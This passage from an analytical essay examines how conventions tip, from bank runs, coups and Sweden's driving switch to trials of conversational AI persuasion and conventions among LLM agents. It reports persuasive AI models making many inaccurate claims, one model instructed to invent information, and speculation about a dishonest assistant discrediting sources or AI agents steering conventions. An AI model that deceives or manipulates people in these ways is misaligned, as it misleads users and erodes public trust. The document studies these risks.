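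A small number of very large depositors drove these runs, and ordinary customers hardly took part. Official insurance covered deposits only up to $250,000. *Dissecting Depositor Flight*, veridelisi's summary of an analysis by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), states that 94 per cent of SVB's domestic deposits were uninsured and that the bank's top depositors held 39 per cent of its deposits. These depositors knew one another and had millions at risk, and they needed to agree with far fewer others than a country's drivers would.

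Official announcements also had unintended effects. Cipriani and colleagues found that on Friday 10 March, withdrawals from the other banks were concentrated in the hours after the FDIC announced that SVB had failed. On Sunday, the government guaranteed all deposits at SVB and at Signature Bank, which had also failed, but 19 banks had runs on Monday. The guarantee covered only those two banks, a limit that Draghi's promise did not have, so depositors elsewhere could only guess whether they would get the same protection.

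The banks that suffered runs tended to have less capital and more uninsured deposits, held by fewer depositors. But many banks that were weaker on these measures had no run, which suggests that chance and public attention also mattered. *Risky Tweets in Quiet Times* (Gam, Liu and Xu, 2026) found a similar pattern in American banks between 2009 and 2022. When a bank's profits were poor, depositors without a stable, mostly insured relationship with it were more likely to withdraw. This response was 74 per cent stronger at the third of banks that got the most attention on Twitter than at the third that got the least. Attention made no difference to stable deposits, or when profits were better than normal. Banks that attract attention may differ in other ways, but comparisons of otherwise similar banks gave similar results.

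Artavanis and colleagues studied withdrawals from a large Greek bank. They attributed two thirds to the bank's worsening condition and the rest to changes in what people expected other depositors to do. If other runs are similar, expectations can do serious damage, but mostly to banks that are already weak.

### Coups and the national broadcaster

An officer who learns that a coup has begun has little time to decide what to do. He wants to be on the winning side, but which side wins depends on what other officers choose. The political scientist Naunihal Singh, in *Seizing Power*, treats coups as coordination games within the armed forces. He drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants and a dataset of 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, and found that success was strongly correlated with the plotters' ability to project control. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*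 adds that people on the spot struggle to tell whether a coup is succeeding, and that choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous.

Coup plotters often head for the national radio or television station because a broadcast can change what officers expect of one another. Suppose an officer would suffer equally from joining a coup that fails and from resisting one that succeeds. He should join if he thinks the coup is more likely than not to succeed. Before the broadcast, he might put its chance at 40 per cent. Then he hears the plotters announce on the radio that they are in charge. A government in full control would probably have kept them out of the station or retaken it, so the broadcast is some evidence that they are winning. He also knows that other officers heard it. If the broadcast raises his estimate and theirs to 60 per cent, the coup may succeed because of it.

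On the evening of 15 July 2016, Turkish plotters seized the state broadcaster and made a newsreader announce that the armed forces had taken power. But private channels stayed on the air. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan appeared on CNN Türk through a video call that the presenter held up to the camera, and urged people to go out into the streets. Mosques repeated the call over their loudspeakers, and a senior general said on television that the coup did not have the army's support. By the next morning the coup had largely collapsed. Singh called it a textbook failure on WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition*, saying that a coup has to appear inevitable.

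The open channels may not have been the main reason the plot failed. The heads of the armed forces had not joined it, so it was weak from the start, and a stronger group might have both silenced the channels and won. The same problem affects Singh's correlation, since plotters who can appear to be in control often have more real control too. The plotters in the Soviet coup of August 1991 included the defence minister and the head of the KGB, and they controlled state television. But the evening news still showed Boris Yeltsin standing on a tank to denounce them, and they gave up after three days.

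When a broadcast helps plotters win a coup, the soldiers guarding the studio have helped too. If the coup succeeds, most soldiers and civil servants go on obeying whoever governs from the capital, so the broadcast has helped change the ruler but left the convention of obedience in place.

### Sweden changes sides

Sweden drove on the left until 3 September 1967, although its neighbours Norway and Finland drove on the right. In a 1955 referendum, about 83 per cent of voters chose to keep left, but Parliament voted in 1963 to change. Before the switch, the government publicised the date everywhere, while engineers rebuilt junctions and prepared new signs. On the night of the switch, the authorities banned most private traffic. Anyone still on the road at 4.50 a.m. had to stop, move to the right, and wait until 5 a.m. before driving on. Accidents fell at first, probably because people drove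 more carefully, and later returned to about their usual level.

The Swedish government permanently ended driving on the left, a convention most voters had said they wanted to keep, in large part by changing what drivers expected of one another. But drivers expected one another to keep right because Parliament had passed a law, and the government could also move the signs and clear the roads. If a newspaper had announced the same date without a law, hardly anyone would have risked their life by driving on the right.

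The voters who chose the left may have objected mainly to the cost and danger of changing. Once the change was certain, they had good reason to switch on time.

In the United States, the Metric Conversion Act of 1975 made it national policy to plan for wider use of metric units, but it left conversion voluntary and set no deadline. It also created a board with only advisory powers, which President Ronald Reagan's administration disbanded in 1982. Americans still measure roads in miles and buy petrol by the gallon. A builder who switched early would have had trouble finding metric timber and workers used to metric plans, and he had no date by which to expect others to switch.

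American officials did set deadlines for alcohol producers, requiring them to bottle wine in metric sizes from 1979 and spirits from 1980, and shops still sell 750-millilitre bottles. Swedish driving is a less exact comparison, because units of measurement are many separate conventions and people who use different ones don't cause collisions. Australia is a closer comparison. Its authorities changed road signs to kilometres in July 1974, and drivers switched with them.

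### What made the difference

The table compares the cases by the conditions that seem to have mattered most.

| Case | Who had to coordinate | Time to check | Gain from moving first | Rival sources | Announcer's power over payoffs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euro, 2012 | Bond investors | Days to weeks | Large | Many | Very high | Fear of a break-up eased |
| First Investment Bank, 2014 | Mostly small depositors | Hours to days | Large | The bank and the central bank | None for the senders | A run, but the bank survived |
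| SVB, 2023 | A close network of large depositors | Hours | Large | The bank's managers | None for people on Twitter | The bank failed |
| Typical successful coup | Officers | Hours | Large if the coup wins, disastrous if not | Few | High, through force | A new ruler |
| Turkey, 2016 | Officers | Hours | As above | Many | Limited | The coup failed |
| Sweden, 1967 | All road users | Years | None, and dangerous | Many, but they agreed on the date | High, through law | Permanent change |
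| US metric system | Most firms and households | Years | Usually a loss | Many | Low | Little change |

An equilibrium is most vulnerable when people can leave it quickly and on their own, those who leave last lose the most, and nobody can check what the others are planning until it is too late. Bank deposits, fixed exchange rates and supplies of goods that shoppers might hoard all fit this description. An army's loyalty fits it less well because joining a failed coup can be fatal, although only a small group has to switch sides. Farrell and Schneier describe common-knowledge attacks on the acceptance of election results. That acceptance also depends on a fairly small number of officials working to a deadline, but they usually have weeks to decide. Language, everyday money and the rule of the road are much less vulnerable, because anyone who changes early usually loses by it and everyone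 can see what other people are doing.

Institutions can also protect a vulnerable equilibrium without controlling what anybody says. If deposits are fully and credibly insured, depositors lose nothing by staying, so they have no reason to withdraw even if they expect everyone else to. This may be why the bulletin in the Bulgarian case attacked the guarantee fund as well as the banks. Rules that delay large withdrawals could give people time to check a rumour, but people who expect a delay might rush to withdraw before it takes effect.

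None of these cases shows a message alone overturning a convention that most people valued. The Swedish government overrode the majority's stated preference by law. The Bulgarian messages came closest to succeeding without any power over payoffs, but they followed a real bank failure and only moved deposits from one bank to others for a year or two. These cases are also famous, and historians rarely record rumours that nobody acted on. The cases can therefore show how an announcement moves an equilibrium, but not how often such attempts succeed.

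## How far conversational AI changes attitudes and actions

The messages in these cases were worded the same for everyone. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can instead hold a separate conversation with each person and answer their objections. The experiments on canvassing and advertising may therefore understate how many people a single source could persuade today. Since 2025, researchers have run several large randomised trials to test this.

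### Policies and candidates

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these trials, with 76,977 British adults and 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated it again. The average conversation took nine minutes. Compared with a control group, the conversations raised agreement by about 9.4 points on average. That average could come from everyone moving a little or a few people moving a long way, so it doesn't mean that 9.4 per cent of people changed sides.

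Hackenburg and colleagues found that talking with a model was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message the same model had written. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, had found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one. Hackenburg and colleagues' result is more convincing because their sample was unusually large.

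Opinions of presidential candidates are harder to change. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which more than 2,300 Americans chatted before the 2024 election with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary on the research, puts the effect at 2 to 3 points out of 100. The effect was 10 points or more when the subject was a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Most Americans had held an opinion of Trump for years and had probably thought much less about psychedelic drugs. People have also had plenty of time to get used to an established convention, so in this respect it is more like Trump than the ballot measure.

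Lin and colleagues also asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day. Americans who had talked with the pro-Harris model were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose Harris than those who had talked with the pro-Trump model, and the equivalent gap for Trump was 2.2 points. The gaps were 8 to 10 points in Canada (about 1,500 participants, according to Scientific American) and 6 to 9 in Poland (about 2,100). Each gap combines the effects of two models arguing for opposite sides, so the effect of one model alone was smaller. In the United States, support for Harris rose by 2.1 points among people who talked with the pro-Harris model.

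### Against advertisements and expert persuaders

Joshua Kalla, who had earlier found that most campaign contact had minimal effects, was one of the first to compare chatbots directly with campaign advertising. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports an experiment from August 2025. Some participants watched a video of under a minute arguing that illegal immigrants should pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. Others discussed the policy with one of four chatbots, none of which refused to argue for it. The video raised the share who supported the policy by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots by 20.3. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), which tested the older model Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a similar setting, had found no significant difference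 between AI and human persuasion.

Chen and colleagues could compare videos and chatbots directly only on this issue, because a technical fault blanked the page meant to show a video against raising the minimum wage. For that video, they took the effect from the earlier study and adjusted it for differences between the two samples. They estimated an effect of 5.9 points for the video, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots. Participants also spent more time with the chatbots, exchanging a median of seven turns in which the chatbot wrote 614 words.

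Even the immigration video had nearly twenty times the effect that Coppock and colleagues found the average advertisement had on voting intentions in 2016. The AI figures therefore look large largely because people change their answers about a policy more easily than their choice of president, whether they hear from a person or a machine.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) tested AI against stronger opponents, who were competitive debaters. All had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could win up to £1,000. The 6,923 people whom the AI and the debaters tried to persuade did not know whether they were typing to a person or a machine. The table gives the average effect of one conversation on agreement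 with a British policy, compared with a chat about something non-political.

| Persuader | Effect in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | 13 to 14 |

During the coaching, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. In a separate experiment, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years asked people to donate part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and the AI by 21.

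### More claims and more false ones

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, whereas the models produced 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models to a debater's length and speed, the models did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12.

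The 2025 trial had already supported the same explanation. Of the eight strategies that Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models, supplying facts and evidence worked best, shifting opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the models were told only to be as persuasive as possible. Two strategies from research on human persuasion did worse than that basic instruction: appealing to the listener's moral values, and deep canvassing, which uses long, sympathetic conversations. Giving the models personal information about the listener added less than half a point on average, which counts against the common fear that AI will find each person's psychological weaknesses.

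The instruction to use facts does not help every model. Chen and colleagues found that it reduced the effect of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from 17.1 to 12.7 points.

Larger models were more persuasive, but training mattered more. Ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points, while two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that seem to have differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. Hackenburg and colleagues also had models write at least a dozen possible replies at each turn. A second model, trained on 56,000 earlier conversations, then picked the reply it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 to 9 points, roughly level with the older version of GPT-4o. If small models can do this, groups defending a convention can probably get a persuasive AI as easily as groups trying to overturn it.

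Making the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Across the whole trial, 81 per cent of their claims were accurate. But when the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, only 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training, the AI made 22 checkable claims per conversation, and about 30 per cent were inaccurate. Lin and colleagues' models were told to stick to facts, but still made more false claims when arguing for right-leaning candidates than for left-leaning ones, according to Vargiu and Nai.

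The models' persuasiveness doesn't seem to come from the falsehoods. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. But false claims didn't put listeners off either. In the 2026 trial, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people who had heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think that their partner had lied. This counts against the fourth premise, that people check what they are told.

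### Getting people to act

People can agree with a chatbot and do nothing about it, so Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to another website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition. Talking with a chatbot for about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

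The conversations that produced the most signatures differed from those that changed opinions most. In the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was only 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type. In the second, supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the least effective at getting signatures, though it still raised the signing rate by 16.2 points. Letting the model combine several techniques, such as asking people to plan when they would act, raised it by 23.7 points.

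Hackenburg and colleagues explain this by distinguishing persuasion from mobilisation. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already had. A source that can get sympathisers to act is a greater threat to conventions that many people privately dislike than its effect on average opinion suggests. But signing a petition takes almost no effort, and a person who signs alone loses nothing, unlike the first person to choose green in the colour experiment.

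### What is left months later

Part of the effect on opinions lasts for weeks. In the 2025 trial, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month, and Vargiu and Nai report that about a third remained in Lin and colleagues' American experiment. In the longest follow-up, in September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the people who had talked with the debaters, canvassers and AI models. Among the 2,782 who rated their opinions again, typically ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had disappeared after four and a half months.

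One much smaller study reports no decay. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people recruited through the University of Hong Kong to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who did her job badly. A chatbot then argued for a more lenient view if the rating was above five and a stricter one if it was below. The high ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0 after the conversation and were at 6.8 two weeks later. The low ratings, which only 26 of the participants had given, rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7. Neither change over those two weeks was statistically significant, although Teng and colleagues describe the effect as growing.

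The design makes these results hard to interpret. People who give an unusually high or low rating tend to give a more moderate one next time, even if nobody has tried to persuade them. The control ratings started near the middle of the scale, so they would have shown little of this drift. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation, but with so few participants the finding needs to be replicated. If it is, it would matter for social norms, which depend partly on what people condemn.

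Regular conversations might also have effects that a single one does not. If a person had one conversation a month and each permanently moved his opinion by 1.5 points, it would move 18 points in a year, not counting the part of each effect that fades. He would probably respond less each time he heard the same case, but Hackenburg and colleagues leave repeated conversations to future research. The figures for single conversations are therefore a poor guide to how much an assistant could change people's opinions over years of use.

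### What a warning does

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had some participants read a warning of a few sentences before a political conversation with a language model. The warning said that people can prompt such models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present only one side of an issue. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, it reduced the change in opinion by 48 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 37 to 60). Telling participants which side the model would take made no significant further difference. Participants' trust in generative AI as a whole did not fall significantly.

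The study, from September 2026, has not yet been peer reviewed, but its result fits the theory of epistemic vigilance. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) also fits the theory. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not reduce persuasion, so knowing only that a message comes from an AI does not seem to help people resist it.

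Warnings also leave much of the effect in place. Lin and colleagues' participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025), and many still shifted their views. Orchinik and Rand's participants read the warning just before they started talking, when it should work best. A company that wanted to manipulate its users would be unlikely to warn them, so they would have to remember a warning from a teacher or a newspaper.

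### Outside the paid survey

Unlike the audiences of real campaigns, participants in all these trials had agreed to take part, and those in the large survey trials were being paid for their attention. The conversations with experts and AI models in the 2026 trial lasted a median of 14 minutes, which Hackenburg and colleagues concede would be hard to reproduce elsewhere. Each conversation covered a single issue, and nobody argued the other side before participants gave their final answers. Vargiu and Nai point out that voters normally hear many competing messages and can ignore the ones they dislike.

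In their 2025 essay *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Felix Simon and Sacha Altay argued more broadly that the effects would be small. They reasoned that people have little attention to spare for politics, and that their votes depend on loyalties and interests that messages rarely change. A shortage of persuasive material never limited political persuasion, so AI can make political content cheaper to produce without getting more people to read it.

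Simple arithmetic supports their point about attention. A chatbot that moves people by 10 points but talks to only 1 per cent of voters shifts average opinion by 0.1 points, while an advertisement that moves people by half a point and reaches 60 per cent shifts it by 0.3 points. The small benefit from personal information also fits their view. However, the trials weaken any argument that AI has little effect on people who talk to it. A widely used assistant also would not have to attract an audience, because hundreds of millions of people already use chatbots every week and some of them ask about politics.

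American campaigns send billions of text messages in each election cycle, and some reportedly now use AI to continue the conversation when a voter replies. The trials took place before the American midterm elections of 3 November 2026 and measured the opinions of recruited participants, so they cannot show whether such messages change election results.

### From ten points to a tipping threshold

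If a source reaches 60 per cent of the population and moves those people by 10 points, average opinion shifts by 0.6 × 10 = 6 points. If this meant that 6 per cent of voters changed sides, a candidate heading for a 47–53 defeat would win 53–47. But 6 per cent is far below the 25 per cent needed to overturn a naming convention in the laboratory. With the same reach, the source would have to move people by about 42 points to shift the average by 25.

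The table repeats the calculation with other figures from the trials, rounding what remained to 40 per cent after one month and 15 per cent after ten months.

| Case | Effect on people reached | Shift in the population at 60% reach |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after a typical conversation | 10 | 6 |
| One month later | 4 | 2.4 |
| Ten months later | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Straight after, with a warning | 5 | 3 |
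| Most persuasive design, straight after | 15.9 | 9.5 |
| The same, among people who disagreed at first | 26.5 | 15.9 |

The last row most resembles an established convention, which most people support at first. Even in that case, the source would need to reach nearly everyone to shift opinion by 25 points, and the effect would soon start to fade.

The comparison is imperfect, however, because an average shift on an opinion scale doesn't show how many people changed sides. In the 2026 trial, 48 per cent of people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking with an AI. If everyone in a population began opposed and the AI reached 60 per cent of them, 29 per cent of the population would become supporters, which is more than a quarter. But someone can cross from opposition to support by moving from 45 to 55 on the scale, and a few would have done so without the AI. Nothing in these trials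 suggests that 15 minutes with a chatbot would turn 29 per cent of people into a committed minority like the one in the naming experiment.

The trials also measured what people thought and did themselves, whereas a convention depends on what they expect of others. A chatbot might change those expectations more or less easily than it changes opinions. The conflicting estimates of public support in Kyrgyzstan had little effect on women's beliefs, but each woman heard only one figure and did not have a conversation about it. If a chatbot could raise expectations by 10 percentage points, people in the payment example who thought 10 per cent of the town used the app would think 20 per cent did, still well below the 50 per cent at which switching becomes worthwhile.

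Thresholds also differ between people, as in Granovetter's model of crowds, so an average shift of 6 points could achieve nothing in one population and start a cascade in another. Unlike a broadcaster, a chatbot could find out who would move first by asking, and the petition trial suggests that it would be good at getting people who are already sympathetic to act. It would therefore be a greater threat to a convention that many people are waiting to abandon than to one like driving on the right, which hardly anyone wants to change.

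## Whether a widely used AI system is still one source among many

The effect of a conversation with a chatbot fades partly because people later hear other things from friends, newspapers and rival chatbots. The optimistic argument relies on people using these other sources to check claims and learn what others will do. It would be weaker if one company's AI were the source of most of what people heard, or if AI systems began to take part in conventions themselves.

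### How much people rely on chatbots

ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users by late September 2026, up from 1 billion in August, according to OpenAI figures in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. That is about one in seven people in the world.

ChatGPT's rivals are growing faster than it is. Infobae's *ChatGPT y Gemini dominan como los asistentes de IA más usados* (2026) reports estimates of visits to the websites of AI assistants. ChatGPT's share fell from 71.8 per cent in October 2025 to 56.4 per cent in September 2026, while Google's Gemini rose from 13.6 to 25 per cent and Anthropic's Claude from 2.3 to 9.6 per cent. Four smaller competitors shared another 8 per cent. On these figures, the chance that two randomly chosen visits went to the same assistant fell from about 54 per cent to 39 per cent over the same period.

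The estimates leave out mobile apps and AI built into other products. Google's AI Mode, which answers questions inside its search engine, has over a billion monthly users, according to the Taiwanese news report *Gemini破10億 流量仍不及對手一半* (林, 2026). Many people therefore use a second company's model without deciding to consult another chatbot.

Far fewer people get their news from AI chatbots. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) draws on an annual survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. The share who used a chatbot for news each week rose from 7 to 10 per cent in a year, but only 1 per cent called AI their main source. Use was highest among the youngest respondents, at 17 per cent, and among people who already followed the news closely. Press Gazette reports that use did not rise in Britain or the United States.

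A third of these users ask the chatbot how reliable a news source is, which would give a dishonest assistant a chance to discredit anyone who contradicted it. But many also check the chatbot's answers. In the 27 markets where the survey asked about this, 9 per cent of people used chatbots for news, and 4 per cent, or nearly half of those users, said they always or often clicked through to the original source. Chatbot users were also more likely than users of search engines or social media to say they clicked through to verify the news.

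The survey probably understates how often people ask AI what others are doing, because someone who asks whether shops still take cash might not call that news. OpenAI claims that ChatGPT now handles about a fifth as many search-like questions as Google, but hasn't explained how it made the comparison.

### How alike the rival systems are

Several competing assistants protect people less if they all give the same answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues (2025) compared over 70 language models and found that they often gave strikingly similar responses to open-ended requests. The researchers asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and reported two main clusters of responses, one calling time a river and the other a weaver.

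Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute much of this. They tested 15 newer models and found one dominant metaphor, a river, which about 80 per cent of the responses mentioned, and many rare ones. They also point out that two answers to the same question will look alike even if they express different ideas, because they share a subject and a format. Between 20 and 32 per cent of such pairs passed the threshold that Jiang and colleagues had used as a sign of convergence. Pairs in the original study passed it two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains. But neither team asked people for metaphors, and people might well have chosen the river too.

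Shared mistakes matter more than shared metaphors when people check one model's answer against another's. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions that had already been settled. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. At that correlation, averaging three models is about as useful as consulting 1.2 independent ones, since 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77) is about 1.2. Averaging three people whose errors had a correlation of 0.2 would be about as useful as consulting 2.1 independent people.

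Part of the correlation may arise simply because all forecasters tend to be wrong when an unlikely event happens. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that models can agree just because they all get the easy questions right and the hard ones wrong. Whether they agree too much therefore depends on how much agreement one should expect.

Spiro also looked for signs that human forecasters had picked up the models' errors after ChatGPT's launch and found none. But the test had only about a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one he estimated, and these forecasters had little reason to copy the models because their own forecasts were more accurate.

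The source of the similarity between models matters for the optimistic claim. If one company instructs its assistant to tell users that most people have given up cash, a user who asks a rival assistant should get a different answer, because the rival doesn't follow that company's instructions. But if every model has learned from the same web pages to overestimate how many people have given up cash, asking a second one won't reveal the mistake. Similarity between models therefore does more to spread accidental errors than to help one company deceive people, unless someone can plant false claims in the training material that all the companies use.

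### Private answers to the same question

Like the CDs in Quialana, a chatbot's private messages should create little common knowledge. But people know that others use the same assistants and may guess that they get the same answers. If Lewis's two friends lost each other in the subway and each asked an assistant where to go, they might both follow its suggestion. Each would need to believe only that the other would ask and get the same reply, not that the suggested place was a good one to meet.

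This would work only if the answers were consistent. If 80 per cent of replies named the same place, as 80 per cent of the metaphors used a river, both friends would get that answer about 64 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8). Personalised answers make it harder to guess what others have been told. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* warns that they could splinter public debate. A company that tailored its message to each user would therefore lose some of its power to coordinate them. It would gain little in return, since personal information hardly makes a chatbot more persuasive.

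Friends who already have a usual meeting place won't ask an assistant where to go. The danger is greater when an old expectation has just become doubtful and people have little time. During a bank run, thousands of depositors might ask the same assistant whether their money was safe. Each would know that the others were probably asking too, so even a cautious answer that mentioned the rumours could lead them to withdraw. This is a conjecture, but it concerns the kind of equilibrium that has proved easiest to move.

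### Conversations that AI replaces

An assistant can also weaken the check that friends provide if people talk to it instead. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationships with a language model for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The researchers report that seeking advice from AI can influence how willing people say they are to seek advice from humans. Five days of arranged conversations can't show whether people actually consult their friends less after years of using an assistant. Asking for relationship advice is also very different from asking what the neighbours will do about cash.

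Even if people keep talking to one another, a chatbot may have influenced what they say. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 83 people talk to a chatbot to prepare for an online discussion with another person. Those whose chatbot had consistently opposed them changed their opinions more than the others did, although they also trusted it less. Those whose chatbot had agreed with them used more agreeable language with the other person.

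The study is small, and its participants had to talk to the chatbot, but it suggests that conversation may be a weaker check than it was for the mixed groups in the campaign-spending experiment. Two friends who have both prepared with the same assistant may be less able to correct each other, and politeness could make them less likely to try.

### Conventions among AI agents

People consult AI, but it can also take part in a convention, as the confederates did in the naming experiment. Several teams have studied this by building populations made up entirely of AI agents, programs that use a language model to decide what to do.

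In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had pairs of LLM agents play a naming game in which they scored when their choices matched. Each agent remembered only its own recent encounters, but the populations still settled on shared names. A population could also favour a particular name even when individual agents, tested before any encounters, showed no preference for it. The bias appeared as the agents built up different memories and responded to them.

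In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) also planted committed minorities. They found that a minority of 2 to 67 per cent, depending on the model, was enough to overturn an established name.

The threshold also depends on which two conventions compete. *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, September 2026) measured this threshold for pairs of equally valid labels. In populations running one DeepSeek model, a minority of 3 per cent could replace one label with another, but reversing the change took more than 63 per cent. For some pairs, no minority was large enough to change the convention.

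An attacker could sometimes get around such an obstacle by moving the population to a third label and then to the one it wanted. Fewer than one in ten of these detours needed a smaller total commitment than the direct route. But because of them, a convention's resistance to its most obvious rival can be a poor measure of how safe it is.

In October, Passaro and colleagues simulated 10,000 agents on networks, using rules of behaviour that an earlier study had extracted from four language models. In the most unequal network, about half of the agents had only four or five contacts, while the best-connected 2.5 per cent averaged 55. The median share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention was 3 per cent when they were the best-connected agents, 16 per cent when they were placed at random, and 35 per cent when they had the fewest contacts. For most of the models, conventions were also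 easier to overturn on networks than in populations where anyone could meet anyone.

Some of this probably applies to people. Human conventions also resist some alternatives better than others, and someone who deals with many people can expose more of them to a new convention. But the percentages don't apply to people. The agents in Passaro and colleagues' simulations remembered only their last five encounters, while the players in the naming experiment seemed to use about twelve. If a quarter of the population is committed and people follow the majority of what they remember, someone with five memories has about a one in ten chance of being misled by an unusual run of encounters, compared with one in seventy for someone with twelve. The simulated agents also all follow the same rules, whereas people differ in how readily they change. People may also have savings to lose or decades of habit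 to break, such as driving on the right, and the agents don't.

In the simulations, an agent scores by matching whichever contact it meets. ChatGPT has more contacts than any person, but it is not a hub in this sense because its users don't have to match it. A shopper who asks ChatGPT about using cash still has to match the shopkeeper on how to pay.

### AI agents in human groups

To see what happens when people do have to match AI, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, put people and AI agents in the same groups. In each of 40 rounds, players were randomly paired, and both partners described the same abstract shape. They then saw each other's descriptions and a score for how similar the two were. Players did not know whether a partner was a person or an AI. The table shows how similar the descriptions within each group were at the end.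 Higher figures mean stronger agreement.

| Share of AI agents | Similarity of final descriptions |
|---|---|
| None | 0.70 |
| 12.5% | 0.75 |
| 33.3% | 0.53 |
| 50% | 0.59 |
| 75% | 0.73 |

A few agents helped people agree, apparently by adapting to them. When agents made up a third or a half of the group, the group agreed less because neither side fully adapted to the other. At 75 per cent the group agreed again, but on the agents' style of description. People in the mostly human groups settled on descriptions with words like "rabbit" and "sit", while the mostly AI groups listed triangles and squares.

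The agents had an advantage that a human minority would lack. They all ran on the same model, so their descriptions were alike before the game began, and they changed less as it went on. People at first resisted copying partners they took to be AI, but gradually gave in as the agents' descriptions became the norm. When agents made up 33.3 per cent of the group, they contributed about 61 per cent of the words in the final shared vocabulary.

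These groups were forming a new convention, so the experiment doesn't show what share of agents it would take to overturn an established one. The 12.5 per cent condition also had only three agents, which makes its small improvement less certain. The most worrying result is that agreement broke down when the share of agents was in the middle of the range. When Chen and colleagues also instructed some agents to stick to their own descriptions, agreement at 33.3 per cent fell by almost another tenth. An attacker who wanted only to stop people from coordinating could therefore do so with fewer agents than it would need to impose a convention of its own. Farrell and Schneier argue that, in elections, preventing coordination can be enough to do harm.

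### When assistants act for their users

AI agents are beginning to take part in everyday transactions. OpenAI's Dots can order groceries and make reservations, and American subscribers can authorise purchases through it, according to RTTNews' *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026). OpenAI also plans to let it join meetings. A shop that sells to such agents has to accept the way they pay, as it does with human customers.

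In the payment example, 10 per cent of the town used the app and the threshold was one half. Suppose agents make some of the town's purchases and their developer has them all pay with the app. If people pay for the rest as before, the app becomes the better choice for everyone once agents make more than 44 per cent of purchases. That figure equals the share of cash users who had to believe the broadcaster's false report. But nobody has to believe anything this time, and the agents won't go back to cash the next day when they find that most people still use it.

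An AI company differs most clearly from a broadcaster in that it could supply the committed minority itself. It would not need to lie, because it would be changing what many of the buyers really did.

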